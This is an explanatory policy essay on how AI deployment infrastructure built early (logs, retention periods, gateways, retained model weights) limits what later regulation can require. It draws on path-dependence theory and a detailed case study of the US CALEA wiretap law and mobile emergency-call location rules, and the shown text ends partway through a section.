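# How early AI deployment infrastructure limits what later regulation can require

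## How systems already built can limit a later rule

The deployment infrastructure of an AI model is everything between the trained model and its users, including the servers that run it, the interfaces that connect it to other software, and the databases that record its use. Companies build these systems to deliver a service, usually before any legislature has decided what regulators will need to see or control. Later rules therefore apply to equipment, contracts and working habits that already exist. Complying may require only a changed setting, or it may take years of rebuilding. Occasionally a rule requires something that nobody can supply any more, such as a record that a company has already deleted.

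### The path of one request

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company pastes a customer's letter into a claims application and asks for a summary and a recommended payment. The application adds its own instructions and sends the request to an AI model that another company runs. The insurer's developers have already decided whether each request carries an identifier linking it to the claim. If a later rule entitles customers to learn whether AI contributed to a decision about them, the insurer will need that link to comply. Without it, the insurer may have records of both the request and the claim but no way to match them.

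The request next passes through a gateway, software that sits in front of models or tools and can check, route, block or record what goes through. The insurer chooses whether all its programs must use the gateway or some may contact the model provider directly. If a law later requires the insurer to be able to stop a particular use of AI immediately, a mandatory gateway lets it do so in one place. Without one, its staff must first find every program that makes such requests.

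The request then travels from the gateway to the provider's API (application programming interface), through which other software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers. The provider decides how much information to require from anyone who opens an account. An email address and a payment card are enough for billing, but not for complying with a rule that bars named organisations from using the model, because the provider cannot recognise those organisations from these details and so cannot turn them away.

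Behind the API, servers compute each answer using the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Providers often replace their models and must choose whether to keep the weights and settings of retired versions. An accident investigator with the legal power to re-run a disputed request would need the exact version that handled it. The servers may belong to a separate firm that rents out computing power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues that such firms serve as "securers, record keepers, verifiers, and enforcers". How useful their records would be depends on how much of a customer's activity their systems let them see.

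When the provider returns an answer, it also writes an entry in its log, an automatic record of what a system did and when. It sets a retention period, which is how long it keeps the entry before deleting it. If that period is thirty days and a regulator opens an inquiry in the third month, the entry has already been deleted. Some business customers also have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider agrees, with exceptions, not to store prompts and outputs after answering.

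Some of these choices are much easier to undo than others. Retrofitting means adding a missing capability to a system already in use. A provider with enough storage can lengthen its retention period for all future requests with a small change to its settings. Retrofitting the claim identifier is harder because the insurer has to change every application that sends requests. If the provider's records are to show the link, the provider also has to accept and store the new field. Retrofitting cannot recover logs or weights that a company has erased. A design choice can therefore make a rule impossible to meet for past events while barely hindering compliance for future ones.

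### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

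Deployment produces both halves of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects show only once firms have put them into products, deployed them at scale and embedded them in social and economic life. The deployment that reveals a harm therefore also creates the installed base, the equipment and software already in use when a rule arrives. A provider designing its first log could easily add almost any field, but could only guess which ones an investigator would someday want. Several years and several incidents later, the provider knows which fields investigators want, but its customers have already written software that depends on the old format.

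A related idea is the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma because a faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but still lack knowledge of harms that have not happened yet. The same paper cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's 1999 argument that technical architecture works as regulation, because design choices shape behaviour and may escape lawmakers' scrutiny. On that view, companies' designs already govern conduct before a law arrives.

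*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. Much of his work concerned what makes a mistake easy or hard to correct. He used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Genus and Stirling list the features he associated with slow, costly correction: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

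By those indicators, much of the request path should be easy to correct. A data centre is similar in many ways to a power station, but a log format or a gateway setting is text that one team can edit. When these are still hard to change, the more likely reason is that many other parties have built systems that depend on them.

### Path dependence and where it comes from

Economists and political scientists use the term "path dependence" for the way past choices make some later choices harder than others. Lock-in is the strong form, in which past choices rule out an alternative in practice.

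*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, so a chance lead for one side grows until everyone drives there. No one could predict in advance which side would win, and it need not be the better one. Once the habit is established, offering individual drivers a small incentive to switch has no effect.

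Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a later numerical example of Arthur's, in which adopters arrive one at a time and choose between techniques A and B. The first adopters of A gain 10 each, rising by 1 with every ten previous adoptions of A. The first adopters of B gain only 4 each, rising by 3 with every ten previous adoptions of B. Each newcomer chooses A, because B still offers only 4 while nobody has adopted it. If payoffs rise in steps of ten, a hundred adopters of A gain 1,450 in total, whereas they would have gained 1,750 if all had chosen B. A could stand for a thin log format that every vendor's tools can handle today, and B for a fuller format that pays off only when most vendors support it. An industry could settle on thin records even though each firm had chosen sensibly.

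Sunk cost is the simplest source of path dependence. A firm that has paid for its equipment will keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running something new. Puffert calls this form trivial because it ends when the equipment wears out.

The need for compatibility can outlast the equipment that first created it. The standard railway gauge of 1.435 metres comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle in England, and Puffert notes that none of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use. The gauge survives because new wheels have to fit the old track, new track has to fit the old wheels, and each line has to connect with its neighbours. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI, where wide use of certain architectures for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) gives organisations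 reason to fit their development processes and skills to them. It adds that other paths remain possible where standards have not yet consolidated.

People's habits can make an existing system harder to change. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, draws on Arthur to include learning among the causes of path dependence, because people get better at using the system they have. Expectations also matter, since nobody wants to back an option that others will abandon. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that early choices become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". Winner thought the original flexibility then vanishes for all practical purposes, a stronger claim than most of the economics supports.

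### The objection that lock-in is rarely a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) argue that stories of this kind prove less than they seem to. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, although nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people miss an improvement that was known and feasible, even after counting the cost of making it. They accept that the first two are everywhere but doubt that anyone has documented the third, and they complain that writers use the plausibility of the weaker claims to support the strongest one.

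They start from Arthur's numbers. If adopters could see the whole table and expected enough others to follow, they would choose B. If only B's owner could see it, the owner could pay the first adopters to start and recover the money later. A can persist as a remediable error only if somebody knows that B is better but has no way to profit from it. Their main historical case is the video recorder, where a head start and an installed base did not keep the earlier format ahead. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975, two years before the rival VHS format reached American shops. Buyers wanted longer recordings, which VHS offered, and by the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States by more than two to one.

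Liebowitz and Margolis adopt a standard of proof from the economist Oliver Williamson and others, under which a critic must name a specific policy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it. To meet this standard for AI deployment, a critic would have to show that a workable alternative existed when the company made its choice, or exists now, and that somebody knew of the need or could have found out. The critic would also have to estimate the cost of the change and compare it with the change's value. Design documents, dated warnings and itemised cost estimates could supply this evidence, but the mere fact that a system is old and awkward could not.

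Pierson has a good reply to Liebowitz and Margolis on why the market did not fix the problem by itself. The mechanisms they rely on work when a firm can capture the gain from a better path, but many gains go to others. A detailed incident log is most valuable to regulators, injured people and competitors who want to avoid the same accident, and the company that pays to store it cannot easily charge them for it. Pierson adds that these correctives are even weaker in politics, where competition and learning work poorly, officials have short time horizons and institutions favour the status quo.

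Puffert instead answers that the cases that interested Arthur and others mostly involved imperfect foresight, so they seldom claimed that somebody had overlooked an available remedy. That seems right, and it matters for regulation because poor logs limit a regulator just as much when nobody foresaw the need for better ones as when somebody was careless. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is relevant to deciding what to do next. If nobody could have foreseen the need, an earlier rule would probably have been a guess, and the better lesson is to keep designs adjustable. If changing an old system would cost more than the benefit, it may be sensible to leave it alone.

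### Five senses of "not feasible"

Companies and officials often call a proposed rule "not feasible" without saying which obstacle they mean. At least five are possible, and each requires different evidence and a different remedy.

- *Technically impossible.* No amount of money or time would produce the result. Nobody can read a log entry that a system never wrote, or recall every copy of a set of weights that strangers have downloaded. This is the strongest claim of the five, and a single working example under comparable conditions refutes it.
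- *Too costly.* Engineers could do the work, but the expense exceeds the benefit or is more than the firm can bear. An itemised estimate is the evidence to ask for, ideally beside the cost of including the same feature at the design stage. A subsidy can remove this obstacle for the firm without any change in the technology.
- *Too slow.* The parties can afford the change but cannot finish it by the deadline, perhaps because equipment takes years to order and install, or because many firms have to move together. A later date or a phased start may be all that is needed.
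- *Legally blocked.* Another law, a contract or a court order forbids the step. A duty to keep prompts for years may collide with a duty to delete personal data. Lawmakers or courts have to resolve the conflict, since better engineering rarely will.
- *Politically resisted.* The step is possible, affordable and lawful, and people with the power to stop it oppose it.

Opponents of a rule can present political resistance as one of the other four. Leach analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about fifteen hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach found that the narratives in the hearings cast alternative approaches to governance as "everything from infeasible to anti-American". This is a reason to ask for the estimate or engineering argument behind a claim that a rule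 is infeasible, though it does not prove any particular technical objection false.

One obstacle can also turn into another. Spending more often increases speed, so "too slow" may mean "too slow at the price we would like to pay". A company that wins a few years' delay by lobbying keeps adding customers and equipment, so a change it once merely disliked becomes expensive.

### Rules that bind only new equipment

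Legislators can avoid much of the cost of retrofitting by exempting systems already in use from a new rule, which is called grandfathering. The US Congress did this for much of the telephone equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Under such an exemption, compliant equipment spreads only as fast as owners replace their old units.

A simple model gives a feel for the pace. Let owners replace a share *r* of all units each year, picking them without regard to age or to whether they already comply, and let every new unit comply with the rule. After one year the old units make up 1 − *r* of the total. In the second year owners replace the same share of those, which leaves (1 − *r*)². After *t* years the compliant share is therefore

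1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

At a replacement rate of 10% a year, 41% of units comply after five years, and reaching 95% takes more than 28 years. At a rate of one third a year, 87% comply after five years, and reaching 95% takes a little over seven years.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. In practice, owners tend to retire the oldest units first. If every unit lasted exactly ten years and ages were evenly spread, half would comply after five years and all after ten. Growth also raises the compliant share, which reaches 76% after five years if 10% of units are replaced each year and the total grows by 20% a year. However, owners may keep equipment longer because it is exempt, which would lower the share. The formula also counts every unit equally, although one large provider's servers may handle more requests than thousands of small installations.

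Its most serious omission is that units depend on each other. Suppose that a usable record of the insurance request requires the application, the gateway and the provider all to comply. If 41% of each kind of system complies, independently of the others, all three comply for only about 7% of requests. Railway gauge is the extreme case, because owners replaced every piece of equipment many times over without changing the standard.

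The replacement rate also varies widely within AI. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can update them all quickly, so *r* is close to 1 and the formula is almost irrelevant. When people have downloaded the weights to their own machines, no one can force a replacement remotely, and *r* may be close to zero.

### The risk of fixing a poor design in place

The difficulty of changing systems already built may favour writing rules early, but early rules can become just as hard to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) leans towards acting early, arguing that early design choices and security protocols will shape long-term governance and that developers should build safety and oversight into early designs.

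A logging law written when AI models mainly answered questions might have required companies to store the text of each prompt and answer. For an agent that can make payments and delete files, the important events are the payments and deletions, but a log could comply with the law and omit both. By then companies would have paid for compliant systems and auditors would have learned to inspect them, so both would have reasons to defend the old format. The sources of path dependence apply to rules as much as to machines, and the status quo bias that Pierson describes in political institutions makes repeal harder still.

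Several authors see this danger in AI law or in the regulation of earlier technologies. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) warns that frameworks designed for current capabilities may suit later ones poorly, and that firms split up their systems to stay below fixed thresholds. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises governance frameworks such as the EU AI Act for relying on categories that assume people can define and contain risk in advance. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, mentions early attempts to regulate cyber activities as examples of over-extension. These brief remarks establish the risk, but none measures the damage or shows how often it occurs.

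Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to fix. A logging law that followed this advice might require companies to be able to add fields and extend retention at a few weeks' notice, and let a regulator set and revise the list of fields. But companies would have to build and test a capability they might never use, and the regulator would have discretion to make demands whose cost nobody could estimate in advance.

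## Wiretap capability in American telephone networks

For most of the twentieth century, American police could tap a telephone with little help from the telephone company. A pair of copper wires connected each customer to the local exchange, and an officer with a court order could attach a listening line to the right terminals. Then telephone companies installed new kinds of switches, the machines that connect calls, and sold features that routed calls away from those wires. In 1994 Congress required the companies to build wiretap capability into their networks. Government auditors followed the work for years, and their figures help separate the technical obstacles from those the law created.

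### Why newer switches were harder to tap

When a suspect forwards calls to another number, the switch sends each incoming call straight there, so an officer listening on the suspect's own wires hears nothing. A mobile phone has no wires to tap, so police depend on the carrier (the telephone company) to pick out the suspect's calls inside a switch. Police also need a spare port on the switch to copy the calls.

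In *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee cited 183 cases, collected by the FBI, in which technical problems had hampered federal, state or local agencies. The most common problem, in 54 cases, was that cellular systems had too few ports, a capacity shortage that carriers could have fixed by buying more. In another 33, investigators could not capture the dialled digits along with the audio. Speed dialling, voice dialling and call waiting caused 20 cases, and call forwarding caused 10. The Committee pointed out that call forwarding had long obstructed taps on analogue networks too, although people called the problem "digital telephony".

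While the Bell system was a monopoly, police could settle each difficulty privately with the local company. After its break-up they had to deal with many carriers, and no law clearly required those carriers to design their networks for wiretaps. Congress had ordered companies in 1970 to give police "technical assistance", but no court had decided whether that duty covered network design.

In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the technical problems were real but that the FBI had not clearly defined its requirements. So when carriers chose switches that would last for many years, nobody could yet have given them a usable specification.

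### What Congress required

In October 1994 Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA. It gave carriers four years to make their systems capable of four things whenever police had a court order or other lawful authority:

- isolating one subscriber's communications and letting the government intercept them;
- supplying "call-identifying information", such as the numbers at each end of a call, where it was reasonably available to the carrier;
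- delivering both to a place away from the carrier's premises;
- doing all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of everyone else's calls.

Congress required these functions but left the choice of equipment to the carriers. It barred law enforcement agencies from requiring or forbidding any particular design. Industry bodies would write the technical standards, and a carrier that followed a published standard counted as compliant. Anyone who thought a standard deficient could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecommunications regulator, to set a better one.

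Earlier drafts of the bill would have banned any new service that police could not tap. The House Judiciary Committee described the final version as the exact opposite, since a carrier could launch a service even if it could not reasonably make it comply. Congress chose to protect innovation and accepted that some untappable services would become part of the installed base.

### The cut-off of 1 January 1995

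Carriers generally had to pay to make equipment installed after 1 January 1995 compliant. For equipment already in place by that date, the Attorney General could agree to pay for the retrofit, and Congress authorised $500 million for this. If a carrier asked for payment and the Attorney General did not agree, the old equipment legally counted as compliant, even if police had no way to use the new functions on it. That status lasted until the carrier replaced the equipment, significantly upgraded it or made some other major modification.

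The law exempted existing equipment unless the government paid to modify it, so it made sense for carriers to wait. In its 1997 reimbursement rule, *Implementation of Section 109 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the FBI confirmed that carriers did not have to spend anything on reimbursable changes before signing an agreement. Without payment, the pace of compliance depended on the replacement rate, as in the formula above. None of the audits measured whether carriers delayed major upgrades to keep the exemption. The EU has since included a comparable exemption for existing systems in its AI Act.

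Congress fixed the $500 million before anyone could estimate what the work would cost. The General Accounting Office had testified that costs would depend largely on standards the industry had not yet written. *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes disputes that the cut-off caused. Industry representatives sued in 1998 over the meaning of "installed or deployed" and lost in 2000. In October 2001, nearly seven years after the cut-off, the FBI was still consulting on what "replaced" and "significantly upgraded" meant.

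### Nine missing capabilities

In June 1996 the FBI published the Electronic Surveillance Interface document, which listed the wiretap capabilities it wanted. An industry group responded in December 1997 with an interim standard, J-STD-025. It adopted many of the FBI's requests but left out nine, which became known as the "punch list". The Justice Department petitioned the FCC in March 1998 to add them.

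| Capability missing from J-STD-025 | FCC, August 1999 | Appeals court, August 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of conference calls the suspect sets up, including people on hold | Required | – |
| Identity of the active parties in a multiparty call | Required | Sent back to the FCC |
| All dialling and signalling by the suspect, including feature keys | Required | Sent back to the FCC |
| Notice of network signals such as ringing or a busy tone | Required | Sent back to the FCC |
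| Timing data that matches call information to the audio | Required | – |
| Digits dialled after another carrier has connected the call | Required | Sent back to the FCC |
| Message confirming that the tap still works | Not required | – |
| Tone warning that the delivery line has failed | Not required | – |
| Notice that the suspect has changed subscribed features | Not required | – |

The Act set a compliance deadline of October 1998, but in September 1998 the FCC extended it to June 2000 because no available technology would let carriers meet even the industry's own minimum standard. When the FCC added six of the nine capabilities in 1999, it gave carriers until September 2001 to supply them. The industry appealed, and the court sent four of the six back to the FCC for further consideration. In April 2002 the FCC reaffirmed all six and set a deadline of 30 June 2002.

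Many carriers did not meet that date either. They had been petitioning for extensions since 2000, first to June 2002, then to June 2004 and finally to June 2006. Under a September 2001 FCC notice, a carrier received a preliminary extension of up to two years just by filing a petition. The FBI complained about these delays but had encouraged many of them by supporting petitions from carriers that supplied a schedule and did not delay work in the areas that mattered most to police.

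The government and the carriers blamed each other for the delays. In 2004 the Office of the Inspector General wrote that carriers had stalled by challenging standards or failing to develop adequate ones. Carriers replied that the FBI was slow to define its needs and opposed any standard that omitted even one item on its punch list. One said that software took 18 to 24 months to develop, so late requirements delayed products. The carrier Qwest said the punch list made up 5% of the capabilities that police required. If so, a dispute over that 5% held up the rest. The FBI objected that CALEA let the industry decide what police needed, and that the bureau had only one vote in each standards body.

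The FBI had a point about incentives. Congress had asked companies to write a standard that would almost entirely benefit others, and Pierson expects markets to correct themselves poorly in that situation. But the carriers' suggestion of adopting the agreed functions first and adding the others later would also have shortened the delay. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, in *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), named the standards process as the main reason work on wireline (fixed-line) equipment remained unfinished. In the previous section's terms, compliance was too slow, but nobody had shown it to be impossible.

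### What $450 million bought

By 2006 the FBI had spent about $450 million of the $500 million. Nearly all of it went to switch manufacturers for software licences, because the FBI expected a bulk purchase to cost less than reimbursing each carrier separately. The spending averaged about $27,000 for each of the roughly 16,800 switches in the FBI's 2004 count. The auditors could not tell whether the price was reasonable, since manufacturers had refused to supply adequate cost data.

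A licence only gave a carrier the right to use the software. The carrier still had to install it, activate it and train people to run it. The FBI estimated that carriers had activated it on only 10 to 20% of wireline switches, about 50% of pre-1995 wireless switches and 90% of newer wireless ones.

The Office of the Inspector General would not vouch for these numbers. Carriers had no duty to report their progress, and the FCC did not know how many carriers there were, because states license them. For 15 to 20% of wireline switches, the FBI assumed compliance because the owners had not asked for more time. The 2004 audit is also inconsistent about the 10 to 20% figure. One passage applies it to all wireline equipment, but another applies it only to switches that already had the software installed. If the second passage is correct, carriers had activated the software on only 4 to 8% of all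 wireline switches.

A voluntary survey suggests the opposite. *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes a December 2005 questionnaire in which 258 carriers reported on 3,858 switches. About 92% of the switches had the software installed and active, yet 1,530 of them, nearly 40%, still could not deliver a compliant wiretap. Only 169 of those lacked the software, and another 151 had it installed but not activated. The other 1,210 had working software, but their staff had not been trained to use it.

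Carriers that answer a voluntary survey may be better prepared than the rest, so the 92% is probably too high for the whole country. The breakdown is still useful because four-fifths of the failures in this sample came from a lack of training, which a count of installed or activated software would not have shown.

### Why the old switches lagged

For the 2006 audit, five wireline carriers gave figures for their own equipment. They appear to show that age decided everything.

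| Carrier | Switches from before 1995 | Compliant | Newer switches (all compliant) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1,900 | 0 | 300 |
| B | 634 | 634 | 113 |
| C | not counted separately | – | 270 |
| D | 1,311 | 989 | 380 |
| E | 290 | 1 | 222 |
| Total | 4,135 | 1,624 (39%) | 1,285 |

This comparison can't separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of the law, because both changed at the same date. Carriers had to make newer switches comply at their own expense but could leave older ones alone unless the government paid, so a gap between the two groups would have appeared even if their switches had been equally easy to modify.

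Several facts suggest that the legal difference mattered a great deal. Carrier B had made all its old switches comply and carrier A none, so age alone did not prevent a retrofit. Carriers whose old switches were still inactive told the auditors that they were waiting for the FBI's money. The FBI's software licences covered both age groups, and by its figures the software was installed on 39% of old wireline switches and 51% of newer ones in 2004. That gap of 12 percentage points is far smaller than the 61-point gap in the carriers' compliance figures, though the two sets of figures cover different carriers and years.

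The best evidence comes from 2005, when the FBI settled with two carriers, paying a total of $4.5 million to activate 1,825 old switches, or about $2,500 each. BellSouth, one of the two, certified its work about five months after signing. At the same price, activating the 2,511 noncompliant old switches in the table would have cost around $6 million. This estimate is rough, because switch models differed and another carrier had opened negotiations by asking for $170 million, which the FBI called completely unjustified.

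By then, however, the old switches mattered less. Portable devices accounted for 88% of the wiretaps that courts authorised in 2004. The auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending its last $45 million on wireline equipment, and in 2007 Congress took back more than $40 million. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, abandoning the remaining retrofits may well have been the right decision. If there was a mistake, it came earlier, when a cheap final step was delayed for years until a standard and a contract were in place.

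### The wiretaps that nobody counted

Where the software worked, CALEA equipment let a carrier's staff start a tap from a central office, often within a day. Officers and company staff once had to be at the switch to set up a tap, and data could take several weeks to arrive.

It is much less clear what police lost elsewhere. In 2004 the auditors asked the FBI to show how far inactive software had prevented surveillance, and the FBI could not. Its officials referred them to the minutes of a police technical forum, but the minutes contained no significant mention of the problem. The officials said people had raised it at the meetings but nobody had written it down. The FBI later produced 57 case examples, including 23 failed intercepts, but none of them concerned a wireline telephone.

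An industry representative argued that the Justice Department would have used its enforcement powers if it had lost important evidence because of carriers' failures. Police reasonably replied that when they knew a carrier could not carry out a tap, they did not spend time and money seeking a court order, so there was no record of the lost wiretap. One local official said that a court hearing against a carrier would take three months to arrange, but investigators needed the intercept immediately.

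Other evidence suggests that the loss on wireline networks was small. Of 641 agencies that told the auditors they had conducted no electronic surveillance in 2004, only eight cited a carrier's inability to provide it. Four wireline carriers said that the share of their intercept orders calling for CALEA features ranged from under 1% to 6.25%. Those shares may be low partly because police gave up on features they knew were missing or too expensive. Congress had required carriers to build the capability but had not required anyone to record when its absence mattered, so a decade later nobody could compare the cost of the retrofit with its value.

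### Extending the duty to the internet

In 1994 Congress excluded "information services" from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, and the House Judiciary Committee said these included internet service providers. But the Act's definition of a carrier let the FCC add a service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service if doing so was in the public interest. The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration petitioned the FCC in 2004 to settle how the Act applied to newer services. In September 2005 the FCC extended the Act to broadband companies that run their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. An appeals court upheld the decision in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009).

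The technical problem had changed by then. A telephone switch needs the dialled number to connect a call, but a broadband provider can forward packets of data without reading who is calling whom. Those details may sit several layers inside the packets, and the provider's equipment generally does not read those layers. The FCC explained this in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) and left industry bodies to decide which information was "reasonably available".

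Existing architecture can affect how much the law requires through the words "reasonably available." The FCC had already decided that, on older telephone networks, information might not be reasonably available if a carrier had to modify the network significantly to reach it, and it had tentatively proposed the same test for the internet. Under such a test, a company whose equipment happens to read the relevant layer must give the police more information than a competitor whose equipment does not. The Justice Department worried that if the FCC considered cost, it might excuse a whole class of carriers when only one or two deserved it.

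The FCC kept a single deadline of 14 May 2007, about twenty months after its first decision. It allowed extensions only for equipment that carriers had deployed before 25 October 1998, and it made carriers pay for anything newer than the 1995 cut-off. Companies could hire outside specialists to do the work, which one internet telephone provider told the auditors would cost it about $100,000 for development, at least $14,000 a month and $2,000 for each intercept. Because Congress had written the Act around functions and included a clause for replacement services, the FCC could apply a telephone law to internet access without new legislation.

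### The exemption for encryption

Regardless of funding or deadlines, CALEA requires a carrier that receives a lawful order to decrypt a customer's communication only if the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the carrier can hand over the communication only in encrypted form. Messaging software mostly falls outside the Act anyway, because Congress classed electronic messaging as an information service.

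The exemption lets a design choice determine what a court order can obtain. A company that decides never to hold keys does not later have to produce readable text under CALEA. As with erased logs, changing the design later would help police only with future messages, unless someone could break the old encryption or get a key from a user's device.

By contrast, the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. WhatsApp and Signal objected that they could not scan end-to-end encrypted messages without weakening security for all their users. In September 2023 a government minister, Stephen Parkinson, assured the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only where scanning was "technically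 feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The Act contains the accuracy requirement, but the broader promise about feasibility was the minister's. Ofcom consulted on the standards from December 2024 to March 2025. By the end of 2025, the dispute was about who decides that scanning is feasible rather than whether the law may demand it. The government had not yet approved any standards, so Ofcom still could not order a company to use the technology.

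### Salt Typhoon and the FCC's reversal

A system that lets telephone company employees start wiretaps remotely can also help spies. In 2024 the US government disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into American telephone companies. The Record reported in *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025) that officials counted at least nine victims. The hackers took records of who had called whom, when and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. Press reports in October 2024 said the hackers had also been inside the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, possibly for months.

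CALEA explains at most part of the breach. Carriers keep call records for their own business, and the hackers got in through publicly known weaknesses that the companies could have fixed. Still, the Act had required carriers across the country to maintain equipment that could secretly copy a chosen person's calls. Congress had seen some danger in this, and Section 105 allows an interception within a carrier's "switching premises" to begin only with lawful authority and the active involvement of one of the carrier's employees. The House Judiciary Committee explained that this would stop police from switching on taps remotely by themselves, but its explanation did not mention foreign hackers.

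On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 obliged carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring multifactor authentication. It also proposed rules requiring a wide range of communications companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans. On 20 November, under a new majority, the FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposal in a party-line vote.

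The FCC's majority argued in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) that section 105 covers switching premises, not a company's whole network, and that "interception" means capturing communications in transit, not stealing stored data. It also held that the FCC can enforce only rules it has adopted under CALEA after public comment, not its own reading of the statute. On policy grounds, the majority objected that the ruling was vague and too uniform for companies of different sizes and risks. It preferred cooperation, noting that carriers had agreed to faster patching, tighter access controls and more sharing of threat information.

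Anna Gomez, a commissioner who opposed the decision, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that section 105 does impose a security duty on carriers and that the FCC has the power to implement it. In her view, voluntary promises gave the public no standard for judging a carrier after the next breach. She pointed out that the existing cybersecurity rules the majority had listed had not dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. She said that if the ruling was unclear or the process poor, the FCC should have improved it through public consultation. She had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking, but her colleagues had declined.

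The majority's reading of "switching premises" is a serious objection to a duty covering every part of a company's network, but a weaker argument for having no rule at all, because the majority said that public rulemaking was the proper way to implement CALEA and then withdrew the proposed rules as unnecessary. A narrower rule could have covered only the systems that start and deliver wiretaps. Congress chose its words when police and telephone staff still met at the switch to set up a tap, and the networks built to comply with CALEA moved that work to central offices. Three decades later, the FCC was arguing over whether a security duty written for the switch also applied to that work in central offices.

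## Locating emergency calls from mobile phones

When someone calls 911, the American emergency number, from a landline, the call centre can usually see the line's address, because the telephone company keeps it on file. Engineers built mobile networks without an equivalent. A network has to track which base station is handling a call, but it can connect the call without a record of where the caller is within that station's area. By 1994 Americans were making almost 18 million emergency calls a year from mobile phones, and in 1996 the FCC ordered carriers to start locating those calls.

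The order was an attempt at technology-forcing regulation, in which a government requires performance that existing products do not yet deliver and leaves companies to develop products that do. Supporters of this approach can accept that deployed systems are awkward to change and still argue that a late rule need not be weak. In their view, if the regulator sets a firm target and deadline, engineers will find a way to work around the limits of equipment already in use.

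### Two ways to find a caller

The FCC's *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1996) required carriers to locate emergency callers in two stages. Carriers first had to pass on the caller's number and the location of the base station that received the call. By October 2001 they had to supply the caller's latitude and longitude to within 125 metres for 67% of calls. In the FCC's *Fourth Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2000), the carrier VoiceStream estimated that knowing only the base station leaves about 14 square kilometres to search in a typical suburb, whereas a circle with a radius of 125 metres covers about 0.05 square kilometres.

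Carriers could measure a phone's position from the network. Several base stations pick up the phone's signal, and equipment compares its arrival times. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors can cause large position errors. Carriers have to install equipment across their networks, but they can then locate phones that customers already own.

The alternative was to put a satellite positioning (GPS) receiver in the handset. This tends to be more accurate under open sky, but it only helps customers who have bought a new phone.

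Carriers at first opposed any fixed schedule, arguing that nobody had standardised, manufactured or field-tested the location systems they would need. Companies selling such systems replied that the systems were available or could be ready in time. In February 1996 the carriers' trade association accepted both the 125-metre accuracy requirement and the five-year schedule in an agreement with three public-safety organisations. The FCC was therefore forcing the technology less than it might appear, since it had trial results and the consent of the industry's representatives. But it had no reliable estimate of the full cost, with figures ranging from $510 million to $7.5 billion depending on the technology.

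### A neutral target that shut out satellite positioning

The FCC set performance targets for carriers and left detailed technical standards to the industry. Such targets should let companies choose the cheapest or best method, whereas a prescribed method reflects only what the regulator knew when it wrote the rule.

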